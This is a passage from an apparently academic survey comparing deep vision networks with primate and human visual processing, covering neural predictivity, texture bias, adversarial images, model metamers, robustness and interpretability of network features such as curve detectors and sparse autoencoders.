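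DiCarlo, Yamins and colleagues (2023) gave a more practical reply in *Let's move forward*. They argued that a theory of vision has to make a prediction for any image, which verbal theories about parts and wholes usually can't do. If a psychological finding is important, researchers can turn it into a benchmark and run every model on it, including any the critics prefer.

These replies answer the second objection fairly well. The best recent networks come close to people on rearranged image patches, a task earlier networks could hardly do at all, so the failures of AlexNet and its successors were not failures of deep networks in general. But if a defender can meet every failure by changing the architecture or the training, then "the brain works like a deep network" rules out very little, and only claims about particular networks are worth testing. The replies also don't solve the fur problem,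 because a benchmark of ordinary photographs can't show which feature was responsible for the predictions, however many models are compared on it.

### When the best-fitting network is the wrong one

Networks with different designs often get similar prediction scores, which suggests that good prediction doesn't require shared features. *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict* (2021) found that networks with a range of architectures predicted human IT equally well after training and fitting to the brain data. The same networks could also explain the quite different responses of V1, with more weight on their early layers. The details of architecture may matter less than what these networks have in common, which is stacked layers of local nonlinear filters, or fitting may hide the differences.

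Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested the second possibility by running experiments in which they knew the right answer. They used a large collection of human judgments about 1,854 photographs of objects. On each trial a person saw three photographs and picked the odd one out. A network can do this task too, by finding the most similar pair and choosing the image left over. If *S* is the similarity between two images, the probability that image *a* is the odd one out is

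*p*(*a*) = exp(*S*ᵦ꜀/*T*) / [exp(*S*ₐᵦ/*T*) + exp(*S*ₐ꜀/*T*) + exp(*S*ᵦ꜀/*T*)],

where the subscripts name the pairs among images *a*, *b* and *c*, and *T* sets how random the choices are. With *T* at 1, a similarity of 2 between a dog and a wolf, and a similarity of 0 between each of them and a car, the network picks the car 79 percent of the time.

Avitan and Golan first fitted 20 networks to 4.5 million human judgments. To fit a network, they multiplied its features by a matrix of adjustable weights, which can stretch, shrink and mix them. They then used one fitted network to generate artificial answers, setting *T* so that these would be as variable as people's. They treated the answers as data from a new experiment and fitted all 20 original networks again, including the one that had produced the answers, learning new weights from scratch for each. If the method works, the network that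 produced the answers should predict them best.

The correct network won more often with more data, but its success rate levelled off below 80 percent, even with millions of trials. Guessing would give 5 percent, so the method is informative. But some networks tended to win when they shouldn't and others to lose when they should have won, and more data of the same kind won't correct this bias. Avitan and Golan traced the errors mainly to the fitting, which changes which images a network treats as similar, and to differences in the number of independent directions in which the fitted features vary.

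Their simulation was also easier than a real comparison in one respect, because the true model was always among the candidates, whereas no network on any leaderboard is the human visual system. The study used judgments rather than neural responses, so the error rate for neural regression could be higher or lower. In an earlier study that Avitan and Golan describe, regression on noise-free network activity correctly identified most networks but not all. Similarity matrices without any fitting have done well at telling cortical areas apart in realistic data, which supports using the stricter method even though its scores are lower.

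Networks can also be compared by how well they control a neuron's firing. In the Kempner Institute's *Parametric Neural Control Differentiates Top Neural Network Models of Primate Visual Cortex* (2026), researchers used leading networks to design images meant to drive a monkey's visual neuron to each of 11 firing rates, some far above any it normally produces. Networks that had predicted responses to ordinary images about equally well differed in how well they did this. Designed images can separate features that always occur together in photographs, so this kind of experiment gets closer to what Bowers and colleagues asked for.

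### Texture in the cortex

Many networks have a preference for texture. This is harder to interpret as a clear difference from people because, in brain recordings, the parts of the visual cortex that respond most to objects seem to have a similar preference.

Jagadeesh and Gardner (2022), in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex*, used photographs of objects to synthesise new images with the same complex features in scrambled positions. An image made from a photograph of a dog might contain patches of fur, an eye and part of an ear, but no whole dog. People who were shown a natural photograph alongside synthetic versions and asked to find the one that differed did so easily.

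The researchers then tried to do the same task using brain scans of the regions that respond selectively to categories such as faces and objects, picking the image that produced the most distinct pattern of activity. This failed to find the real object. The same procedure also failed with a model of macaque IT and with convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. Activity from the same brain regions could predict how people performed when sorting images into categories, so the scans weren't simply too noisy.

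The networks' failure is not very surprising, because the scrambled images were made by matching a network's own features, but that doesn't explain the result for the cortex. A scan pools the activity of many neurons, which might blur information about where each feature is, though some of that information survived. When Jagadeesh and Gardner weighted parts of the response differently, choosing the weights for each image, the natural arrangement stood out more. They suggest that these regions supply a set of texture-like features, which the brain combines in new ways to recognise whatever object it needs to.

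Electrodes avoid the problem of pooling. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* recorded directly from macaque IT while varying the shape, texture and pose of objects independently, so responses to texture could be told apart from responses to shape. It too found a bias toward texture.

If this is right, part of the difference between people and networks comes from how later stages use the responses in IT, not from IT itself. Someone shown a cat with elephant skin says "cat", although the responses in IT may reflect the skin at least as strongly as the outline. This would also fit the experiment in which a transformer became very good at naming shapes after only its last layer was retrained.

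It also suggests that networks may predict activity in the visual cortex well because both represent texture. If so, good predictions would tell us little about how people see whole objects. Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, looked for evidence of this in electrical recordings from the scalps of 57 people. The participants watched a stream of images, each shown for 100 milliseconds. There were 200 photographs, each in three versions: the original, a synthetic texture with no recognisable object, and the object cut out of its background.

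The researchers compared dissimilarity matrices from 22 electrodes at the back of the head with matrices from five networks, including a vision transformer. They fitted the mapping between the two sets of matrices on some participants and images and tested it on others. When people viewed the original photographs, a network's responses to those photographs predicted their brain activity only slightly better than its responses to the textures did. The textures contain no objects, so most of this predictive accuracy can't have depended on recognising objects. The match was closest when people viewed the textures.

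However, scalp electrodes pick up a mixture of signals from many brain areas, and the early visual areas respond strongly to local patterns whatever the object is. The short exposures may also have favoured the first, coarser stages of processing. The finding is therefore better evidence about the visual system's overall response to a glimpse than about IT. *Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (2026) takes a similar position in its title and points out that models that recognise objects more accurately don't reliably predict neural responses better.

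"Texture" can mean several things, and networks don't all represent it the same way. *Texture Representations in Deep Vision Models* (de Paolis, Baroni and colleagues, 2026) compared one convolutional network with three vision transformers, using textures made with three algorithms. The transformers represented the textures similarly to one another but differently from the convolutional network, and were better than it at predicting how well people recognised them. So even if people and a network both rely on texture, they may not pick up the same properties of it.

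### Which dimensions they share

A single score can't show what two systems have in common. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) compared people and the convolutional network VGG-16 on separate dimensions, such as how animal-like, round or green an object is. They had the network do the odd-one-out task, choosing by how similar its internal responses to the images were. They then worked out a small set of dimensions that could account for its choices, and did the same separately for people's choices. Each image has a value of zero or more on every dimension, so dimensions can't cancel each other out, which makes them easier to name.

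People and VGG-16 both used some dimensions about meaning and others about appearance, but meaning dominated in people and appearance dominated in the network. Even when a dimension in the network seemed to have an obvious interpretation, comparing it directly with the human dimensions often showed that people and the network treated images quite differently.

Some of this gap may come from the task. A person who groups a hammer with a saw and leaves out a baseball bat is using knowledge of what tools are for. The network was trained only to label pictures, which requires little of that knowledge. VGG-16 is also an old network, and a newer one trained on captions might learn more of what people know.

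*Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models* (Hebart, 2026) extended the approach to 162 models. Some dimensions appeared in many models, while others appeared in only one or a few. The recurring dimensions were easier to interpret and more closely related to image content. Models with more of them also better predicted responses in macaque IT and human similarity judgments. Differences in architecture, training goal, data, size and accuracy did not explain why these dimensions arise, so engineers don't yet know how to produce them deliberately.

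Dimensions a network doesn't share with the brain barely affect its neural predictivity. Suppose one unit in a network responds to fur, another responds to a watermark in the corner of the picture, and a neuron in the brain responds to fur. Regression gives the watermark unit a weight of 0, and the network predicts the neuron perfectly. If a thousand more units responded to other things the brain ignores, the score could stay the same.

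*Reverse Predictivity* (Muzellec and Kar, 2026) therefore ran the regression backward, predicting network units from IT neurons. According to York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026), the study used 1,320 images of ten kinds of object and another 300 in styles such as outlines and drawings. Networks that explained about half of the variance in IT often contained many units that IT could not predict. The units that IT could predict were better at predicting behaviour.

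Electrodes record only a small part of IT, so some of the unpredictable units might match neurons that nobody recorded. Muzellec and Kar addressed this by predicting one monkey's neurons from another's, which worked equally well in both directions. Small samples of neurons can therefore predict each other, and the asymmetry appears only when one of the two systems is a network. Missing neurons are unlikely to explain most of the asymmetry, though they might explain why units with very specialised responses are unpredictable.

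These results seem to conflict with a 2025 study by Chen and Bonner, who found that brains and very different networks share a small set of universal dimensions. Mineault suggests that both findings can be true, because the methods weight the same activity differently. In a network with 5 shared dimensions, each with a variance of 18, and 100 private ones, each with a variance of 0.1, the shared dimensions make up less than 5 percent of the dimensions but 90 percent of the variance. A similarity matrix mostly reflects the shared dimensions, while a method that examines units one by one can also detect the private ones.

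Private dimensions with little variance may still affect a network's answers, particularly if someone alters an image to exploit them. Consistent with this, Muzellec and Kar found that IT responses predict more of the internal activity in networks trained to resist adversarial images than in ordinary networks.

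## What altered images reveal about each system

Ordinary photographs rarely show which features a network uses, so researchers also compare networks with people on images altered in one of two main ways.

An adversarial image is an image altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel it. A person still sees a dog, but the network labels it "wolf". A model metamer is a synthetic image that produces nearly the same activity in a chosen network layer as a natural image does. The network still labels the metamer of a dog photo "dog", but a person may see only coloured static. Adversarial images therefore test for changes that affect the network but not people, while metamers test for the reverse.

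### How small changes add up

A program makes an adversarial image much as it trains a network, but it adjusts the pixels instead of the weights. It calculates how a slight change in each pixel value would affect the score for a wrong label, then moves the values in the direction that raises that score. A limit, ε, keeps each value within a few steps of its original on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

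A weighted sum shows why such small changes can be enough. Suppose the score for "wolf" is Σ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ, where *x*ᵢ are the pixel values and *w*ᵢ are the weights. If the program raises every value that has a positive weight by ε and lowers every value that has a negative weight by ε, each change pushes the score up, and the total change is

Δ*s* = ε Σ |*w*ᵢ|.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, and each value moves by 1/255 in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by 150,528 × 0.01/255, or about 5.9. Nobody would notice the change to the image. In the earlier example, the photograph's scores were 2 for dog, 1 for wolf and 0 for cat. Adding 5.9 to the wolf score alone would raise its softmax value from 0.24 to 0.99.

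If the same values moved up or down at random, most of the changes would cancel out and the score would typically shift by only about 0.015. This is why faint camera noise does little harm. A deep network can behave roughly like a single weighted sum when the changes are small. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) lists this "local linearity" among several proposed explanations for adversarial examples. It can't fully explain them, because neurons also add up many weighted inputs and people seem much harder to fool.

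Salvatore and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. They estimated how many independent directions the images that a network confidently assigns to one category can vary in. For small images with 3,072 values, the estimate was about 3,060 for a standard network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one category. If the images that a network counts as "cat" fill nearly the whole space, every photograph of a dog has one close by. Across 18 networks, those with fewer such directions resisted attacks better, as the explanation predicts. However, people also recognise cats in cartoons and noisy pictures, so the gap between people and networks may be smaller than the one between 10 and 3,060.

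### Whether adversarial images affect people

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) designed images to be more likely than usual to affect people's answers. They altered each photograph to fool ten convolutional networks at once, because an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. They also blurred the networks' input away from the centre, as the eye does. They changed pixel values by up to 32 steps out of 255, so people could see the alteration, but it generally didn't change their answer if they had unlimited time.

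In the experiment, 38 people saw images for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of noise patterns, and chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". They were less accurate on photographs altered toward the wrong label than on the originals. Any visible noise might have that effect, so the researchers also flipped the altering pattern upside down before adding it to the photograph. This kept the amount of noise the same but almost never changed a network's answer. People made more errors with the upright pattern than with the flipped one, though the difference was only borderline for pictures of spiders and snakes.

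*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports the size of this effect for an experiment with the same design and number of participants, apparently using the same data. The error rate was higher with the upright pattern, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference. Cohen's *d*, the difference in averages divided by the standard deviation, was 0.66; by convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

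Part of the increase may have occurred because the patterns covered up important details. When 50 other people classified cats and dogs without a time limit, they still made errors on 13.5 percent of the altered images and 8.9 percent of the controls. Another condition in the 2018 study avoids this problem. People saw, for example, an airplane altered toward "dog" and had to choose between "cat" and "dog". There was no cat or dog to cover up, but people still picked the targeted label more than half the time. The pattern must have contained some information about the targeted class that people could use.

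Veerabadran and colleagues then tested fainter changes, of 2 to 16 steps. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments. They saw two versions of the same photograph side by side, and both stayed on the screen until they answered. In one experiment, for example, the photograph showed an omelette, with one version altered toward "cat" and the other toward "truck". In some blocks of trials people chose which version looked more like a cat, and in others which looked more like a truck. Their answers changed with the question, so they can't simply have been choosing the clearer image.

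On average, people chose the version the networks favoured 5 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. With changes of only 2 steps, they chose it on 52 percent of trials, a real but tiny effect (Cohen's *d* of 0.18). A network that the researchers hadn't used to make the images chose it 85.3 percent of the time. The human effect appeared only when people compared two nearly identical pictures. When they classified a single altered image, they made few errors, even with changes of 16 steps.

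When 396 people compared images altered by a vision transformer with images altered by a convolutional network, they clearly preferred the transformer's as examples of the targeted category (*d* = 0.91). The transformer's changes followed edges in the photograph more closely, and this difference was weakly related to people's preferences. But separate tests of each network's images found no reliable difference between them (52.5 versus 51.5 percent).

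These experiments may still underestimate how vulnerable people are. A program with access to every weight in a network can calculate the most damaging change to an image, but nobody can do this for a brain. Elsayed and colleagues suggest that feedback and sideways connections may protect people who have time to look. They also raise the possibility that people remain highly vulnerable to other attacks, which nobody can make using feedforward networks.

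### Guessing the network's answer

Some attacks don't start from a photograph. They produce "fooling images", such as abstract shapes or coloured static, that a network confidently labels. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether people could work out the label. In their first experiment, 200 people viewed 48 of these images and, for each one, chose between AlexNet's label and one taken at random from another image. They picked AlexNet's label 74 percent of the time, where chance would give 50 percent.

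Zhou and Firestone then offered all 48 labels at once. The average person matched AlexNet on about 10 percent of images, compared with 2 percent for guessing, and agreement was no better than chance for 21 of the images. Zhou and Firestone's finding that 88 percent of people still agreed with AlexNet more often than chance greatly overstates the agreement, because matching the network on just 2 of the 48 images counted as above chance, as Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020) point out in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*

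Dujmović and colleagues suspected that people were using obvious features to rule out most of the labels. To test this, they showed people ten of the images, each with the network's label and three rivals that shared those features. For an image containing a glowing orange curve, the network's label was "volcano" and the rivals were "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". People agreed with the network 28.5 percent of the time, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. Another group, who saw randomly chosen rivals, agreed 49.8 percent of the time. The network had been more than 99 percent confident in its labels with all 1,000 available.

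The researchers chose the rivals by eye to make the task difficult, but people would not confuse a real photograph of a volcano with a table lamp. The experiment therefore shows that people see some of the resemblance but need much more evidence than the network to choose a single label.

Zhou and Firestone offer another reason why the network's answers seem so strange. People distinguish what something looks like from what it is, so they can say a cloud looks like a dog without believing it is one. A classifier with a fixed list of labels can't make this distinction and has to pick a label. Its confidence may also mean less than it seems to, because softmax compares the labels only with each other. An image that looks only slightly like a bagel can get a high value for "bagel" if the other labels fit worse.

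Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could guess the classifier's label when the changes are spread thinly over a whole photograph. They argue that failure would mostly reflect the limits of human eyes, and even of computer screens, since some changes are too small to alter any pixel on a monitor. This explains the faintest attacks well. It doesn't explain why the visible patterns in the 2018 experiment changed so few answers when people had time to look, and it can't explain metamers, which visibly differ from the original photograph.

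### Images a network can't tell apart

The word "metamer" comes from the study of colour, where it refers to physically different lights that look identical. Networks have metamers because their layers discard information. The edge filter in the earlier example outputs 0 for both a uniform patch and a horizontal edge, so a later layer that received only this output couldn't distinguish them. Discarding information is often useful, since a classifier has to ignore where a dog is standing in the picture. Researchers can use metamers to check whether a network ignores the same differences that people do.

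In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) made metamers from random noise. A program adjusted the pixels of the noise until it produced nearly the same activity in one layer of a network as a photograph did. The program discarded the result unless the network also gave the two images the same label. People then sorted the metamers into 16 categories.

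The first experiment used five networks and 22 people, and the second used five networks trained on larger collections of images and 21 people. Metamers from early layers looked much like the original photographs. People recognised fewer metamers from later layers, and by the last layers their accuracy was close to the 6 percent or so expected from guessing. Networks trained without labels produced similar results, so category labels aren't the cause. Training on repainted photographs, which greatly raises shape bias, made the metamers no easier to recognise. Feather and colleagues also tested two speech-recognition networks, whose late-layer metamers sounded like noise.

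This is strong evidence that the networks discard information that people need. It does not show that every image with matching activity looks like noise, because the original photograph also matches and the program always started from noise. When the researchers biased the program toward smoother images, the metamers from one network became easier to recognise, though they were still much harder to recognise than photographs.

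Other networks usually failed to recognise these late-layer metamers too. Across all networks and layers, the metamers that other networks recognised were mostly the ones that people recognised. Much of the gap therefore comes from quirks of individual networks rather than a general difference between people and machines. A follow-up, *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025), supports this by showing that matching the activity of several convolutional networks at once can produce natural-looking, recognisable images even from late layers.

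People might have similar personal quirks. Nobody can check, because making a person's metamers would require detailed access to their brain activity. Feather and colleagues reply that changes in training and design removed many of the quirks from networks, so they aren't inevitable in a recognition system. That is a reasonable argument, but it doesn't show how many of these quirks people have.

Networks that predicted neural activity better also did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 networks, the correlations between metamer recognisability and prediction scores for V1, V2, V4 and IT were modest at best, and none was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. This fits the earlier evidence that these scores miss much of what a network does differently from the brain.

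### Whether robust networks are more human-like

The usual defence is adversarial training, which creates adversarial versions of the training images at each step and trains the network to label them correctly. Researchers measure the result with robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still labels correctly under the strongest attacks they have. The true figure may be lower, since someone could invent a better attack.

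*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for four of the more robust ImageNet classifiers under attacks that could change each pixel value by at most 4 steps out of 255.

| Network | Type | Accuracy on ordinary images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 74.7% | 49.7% |
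| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 79.7% | 62.3% |

This is a large improvement over standard training, which can leave a network with a robust accuracy of zero. But even the best of the four loses more than 17 points of accuracy to changes that people would barely notice. Salvatore and colleagues conclude that, after a decade of work, networks are still far less robust than human vision.

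Robust networks resemble people more in some ways. In the metamer experiments, adversarial training made late-layer metamers easier for people to recognise, while training with equally large random changes did not. Linsley and colleagues found with ClickMe that an adversarially trained network came closest to matching the regions people chose as diagnostic. They also found that training networks on those choices made them respond to attacks more like people do.

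However, more robust networks aren't reliably more similar to human vision. Feather and colleagues compared 25 adversarially trained networks and found no significant correlation between robustness and how recognisable their metamers were (0.31, *p* = 0.10). They also compared two modified versions of AlexNet that were about equally robust. One had a first stage modelled on V1. The other blurred its feature maps before shrinking them, which prevents fine patterns from turning into false coarse ones. The blurring network's metamers were much easier to recognise, even though the V1 network was more directly based on the brain.

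Adversarial training teaches a network to keep its answer when an image changes slightly, but doesn't teach it to change its answer when the image becomes unrecognisable.

Reznik and colleagues tested robust networks on harder images. They used an image-generating program to find images on which two of the four networks in the table confidently disagreed, such as when one answered "lion" and the other "golden retriever". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each of the 1,008 images. Each network matched people's choices between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the time, whereas the majority choice of the other participants matched a person's choice about 86 percent of the time.

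The networks' average of about 50 percent is partly a result of the design, because when two networks give opposite answers, any choice a person makes agrees with exactly one of them. The experiment does show that people didn't consistently side with any of the four networks, including the most robust. A better measure of the gap between networks and people comes from 17 other robust networks, which the researchers had not used to make the images. These agreed with individual participants 67.3 percent of the time, compared with 81.3 percent agreement between participants. The gap is probably smaller on ordinary photographs, because the researchers chose the altered images to be difficult for robust networks.

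### Whether the network's answer is a mistake

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) traced adversarial examples to "non-robust features", patterns that predict the label very well in ordinary images but that a tiny alteration can change. An adversarial image therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned something meaningless.

In one experiment, researchers altered photographs so that a classifier would give them the wrong label, then trained a new network on the altered photographs with those wrong labels. A photograph of a dog, for example, might be altered toward "cat" and labelled a cat. To a person, the whole collection would look mislabelled, yet the new network classified ordinary photographs well. The faint patterns added by the alterations must therefore have contained real information about cats. In another experiment,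 the researchers removed such patterns from the training images. Networks trained on the resulting images were significantly less accurate on ordinary photographs, according to Buckner.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) argues that these results also explain why an image made to fool one network often fools others. Networks with different designs and training images learn the same features because they are reliably present in photographs. The slight preferences Veerabadran and colleagues found in people fit this explanation, since people seem to pick up a little of the same information.

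Buckner infers that a network's classification of an adversarial image is not necessarily a mistake. If the features the network uses do predict the category, people may ignore them only because their eyes or minds can't detect them. Counting the classification against the network would then reflect what Buckner sees as a wider bias against machines. Buckner also points out that a network has outperformed specialists at predicting how proteins fold, and suggests that such success may depend on patterns too complex for people to notice.

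The inference can fail when someone needs the label a person would give. Zhou and Firestone imagine an attacker who alters a speed limit sign so that a self-driving car reads 45 as 75. The pattern on the sign might be excellent evidence for "75" on ordinary signs, but the limit is still 45, because a sign means what drivers read on it. The attacker has broken the usual connection between the pattern and the label, so the pattern's reliability on other signs doesn't help a passenger in the car.

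Buckner's argument shows that the network's method can be sensible, but not that its answer is correct. A birdwatcher who hears a recording of a nightingale and concludes that one is nearby has used good evidence and is still wrong. The network's answer is wrong even by the standard of its own training, which rewarded it for giving the labels people had chosen.

Buckner's argument is stronger where human judgement doesn't determine the right answer, as with the shape of a protein or the presence of a disease. In these cases, a feature that no person can see may still be good evidence. But altering a scan's pixels doesn't alter the patient, so a diagnosis that changes with the alteration is unreliable. A feature can also fail on unaltered images if it is a shortcut that predicts the disease in one hospital's images but not in another's.

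The argument works best for fooling images. They have no correct label, so a network that must assign one isn't making the same kind of mistake as a network that labels a dog a wolf. People also partly agree with some of the labels it assigns. Still, someone who relied on the network would want it to indicate that the picture shows nothing.

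## What it means for a classifier to be opaque

Testing a network with altered images shows what it responds to, but not how it gets from pixels to a label. A system is opaque to the extent that nobody has an accurate, understandable explanation of how it reached its output. People often call such a system a black box, but that phrase has at least four meanings, and a network and a brain differ on most of them.

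### Four meanings of "black box"

Some classifiers are opaque because their owners keep them secret. A company that sells a medical classifier may refuse to release the weights, and then patients can't have it inspected, even if it is simple. Publishing the weights ends this kind of opacity. Nobody keeps the human visual system secret, though a person can decline to say what they saw.

A published network can still be unintelligible. *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* (Peters, 2022) repeats another writer's description of such systems as a "mathematical glass box", because someone could compute every step in them. One obstacle to understanding those steps is size. Some networks have billions of weights, and reading a billion of them at one per second would take about 32 years. Another obstacle is that the effect of one weight depends on many others. Peters notes that people often regard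 this second obstacle as opacity in principle, which no amount of patience would overcome. That may be true of whole networks, but researchers have made sense of some small parts.

The brain is unintelligible too, and it is harder to inspect. Nobody can list the strengths of a living person's synapses. Anyone with a copy of a network can change one weight, run the same photograph again, compare the outputs and undo the change. Neuroscientists can disturb small groups of neurons in a monkey, but they can't copy its brain for comparison.

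A system may also be opaque because it cannot give reasons for its outputs. A standard image classifier outputs only scores, whereas a person who says "dog" can add that they noticed the ears. Multimodal models can also give reasons, so this difference between people and machines has shrunk. The reasons that people and models give may not be true.

Finally, a system may be opaque because its internal activity is hard to record. This isn't a problem for a published network, since a program can record the activity of every unit for every image without disturbing the network. Brains are much less accessible. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, recorded from macaques through implanted arrays with 16 to 32 working electrodes, most of which picked up a small cluster of cells rather than a single neuron. Brain recordings still contain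 a lot of information, although working out from them what someone sees doesn't explain how the person recognises it. According to *Brain2GAN*, early studies identified which simple patterns or digits someone was looking at, and later ones attempted natural images.

### Causes and justifications

Buckner separates requests for the cause of a label from requests for a reason to believe it. "Why did the model do that?" and "How do I correct an error?" are about causes. "When can I trust you?" is about whether the answers are correct, and a good reply might not mention causes.

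An explanation of what caused a classifier to produce a label may give no reason to believe the label is correct. A network labelled a picture of a panda "panda" with 57.7 percent confidence. After Ian Goodfellow and colleagues added noise too faint for people to see, the network labelled the picture "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence. The noise caused the change, since nothing else about the picture was different. Someone with access to the weights could trace how the small changes added up from layer to layer, but even a complete account of this would give no reason to believe that the animal is a gibbon.

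Someone could defend a network's label of "panda" for a picture by pointing to the black patches around the animal's eyes. That is a good justification, because pandas have such patches, but the network may have relied on something else, such as the background.

Programs that explain a network's decisions can blur this distinction. LIME, a well-known example, makes small changes to an input, records how the network's output changes, and fits a simple weighted sum that imitates the network for similar inputs. It might report that a classifier recognised an acoustic guitar by its bridge and fretboard. This explanation is post hoc, meaning that a separate process produced it after the network made its decision. Peters points out that the network never computed LIME's simple sum. He also quotes the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who says that a completely faithful explanation would equal the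 original model and so make the model unnecessary.

Rudin is right about complete copies, but a useful explanation can leave things out. An explanation is faithful if it names the factors that caused the decision, and a short list of the main ones could be enough. Such a list is hard to check, and users' satisfaction is a poor test of it. Buckner shows this with a program that explained moves in the video game Frogger by borrowing reasons that human players had given in similar situations. People preferred these reasons to the program's own confidence values, which were probably closer to the real cause.

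### Curves and dog heads in a convolutional network

One way to study causes is to look for the role of each unit inside the network. In activation maximisation, a program starts with a random image and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to make one unit more active, as *Characterization of deep neural network features by decodability from human brain activity* describes. If *a*(*x*) is the unit's activity for image *x*, each step is

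*x* ← *x* + η · ∂*a*/∂*x*,

where η is the step size, as in training. This is nearly the calculation behind an adversarial attack, with a unit inside the network as the target instead of a label. The resulting images can be strange. When Google researchers applied the method to a network called Inception, they got hybrids that they named "pig-snails" and "camel-birds".

Such an image shows what activates a unit most, which may be unlike anything in a real photograph. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) therefore collected several kinds of evidence about units they called curve detectors in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. Each unit responds to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels at a particular orientation, and together the units cover all orientations. Activation maximisation produced images of curves, and the photographs that activated a unit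 most contained curves at the expected angle. Drawn curves also activated the units, while straight lines and sharp corners had little effect. When the researchers gradually rotated a photograph, one detector stopped responding and the next started.

The weights provide even better evidence. A 5 by 5 grid of weights connects an earlier, simpler curve detector to a later one with the same orientation. The positive weights form a curve, surrounded by small negative or zero weights. The later unit therefore adds up short pieces of curve that lie end to end. Earlier detectors with the opposite orientation inhibit it. The team then set the weights of a new network by hand to carry out this procedure. *Curve Circuits* (2021) reports that the handmade units responded to drawn curves of many sizes and orientations much as the learned ones did. This test is demanding because a mistaken account of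 the weights would probably have produced units that responded to something else.

Olah and colleagues call a group of connected features like this a circuit. Another circuit detects dogs' heads across four layers. It has separate pathways for heads facing left and right that inhibit each other, and later units respond to heads facing either way. Some units in the circuit respond to a head joined to a neck only when the head is on the correct side. The network is therefore somewhat sensitive to how the parts are arranged, although a network could detect dogs from eyes, fur and snout in any arrangement. The finding doesn't establish how much the final label depends on the arrangement, since other connections bypass the two pathways.

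Even the curve detectors are not fully understood. For *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), one of the researchers sorted more than 800 images by hand without seeing how strongly a particular detector had responded to them. The strongest responses were to clear curves, but such responses were rare. When the team weighted the images by how active they made the detector, clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55 percent of the total. *Curve Detectors* attributes the rest to noise and to faint curves that the sorter missed, which is plausible but unconfirmed. Tiny changes in a curve's angle could also alter the response dramatically.

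### Features spread over many units

Many units have no single role. One in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that these share. They also found a unit that detects cars from windows above wheels. The network spreads this car feature over several units in the next layer that mainly detect dogs, instead of passing it on to another car detector.

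Storing several features in the same units, which is called superposition, probably saves space. A layer with *n* units has only *n* directions at right angles to one another, but vastly more that are nearly at right angles. As long as cars and dogs seldom appear together, later layers can tell the two features apart. But superposition makes the weights much harder to read. If two connected units have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

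Sparse autoencoders try to undo this mixing. An autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite a layer's activity *e* as a sum of features,

*e* ≈ *b* + Σₖ *z*ₖ*d*ₖ,

where *b* is a constant, each *d*ₖ is a pattern of activity across the layer's units, and *z*ₖ is the strength of that pattern for a given image. There are usually more patterns than units, but training pushes most of the strengths to zero, so that only a few features describe each image. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used this method and found curve features for some orientations that no single unit had covered.

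Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, described the same units in a third way. Their method groups patterns into blocks, so that a feature can have an internal layout. They found one continuous range of curves that all the curve detectors read from. They also tested the method on artificial data with known features. Three versions of the method recovered between 93 and 97 percent of the variance in each feature, compared with about 53 percent for an ordinary sparse autoencoder. They had built the data to fit the method's assumptions, so it may do less well on real networks. The three descriptions are compatible, but researchers evidently haven't settled what the basic parts of a network are.

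A good reconstruction does not make the features intelligible either. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision network and image collection. The autoencoders reproduced 89 to 99 percent of the variance in the networks' activity. To measure intelligibility, the researchers gave a language model written descriptions of small patches from five images, along with a feature's activity in each patch. The model generated an interpretation of the feature and used it to predict the feature's activity in ten other images. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity ranged from 0.02 to 0.43 across the combinations.

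Some of those low scores may be due to the written descriptions, which leave out visual detail. But people also found the task hard when they worked from the images themselves. In a small survey covering two features, which seemed to represent branches and water, participants' average scores were 0.51 and 0.63, below the model's 0.66 and 0.88. Other common measures of interpretability mostly did not agree with this one or with each other, so it is unclear how to tell a meaningful feature from a meaningless one.

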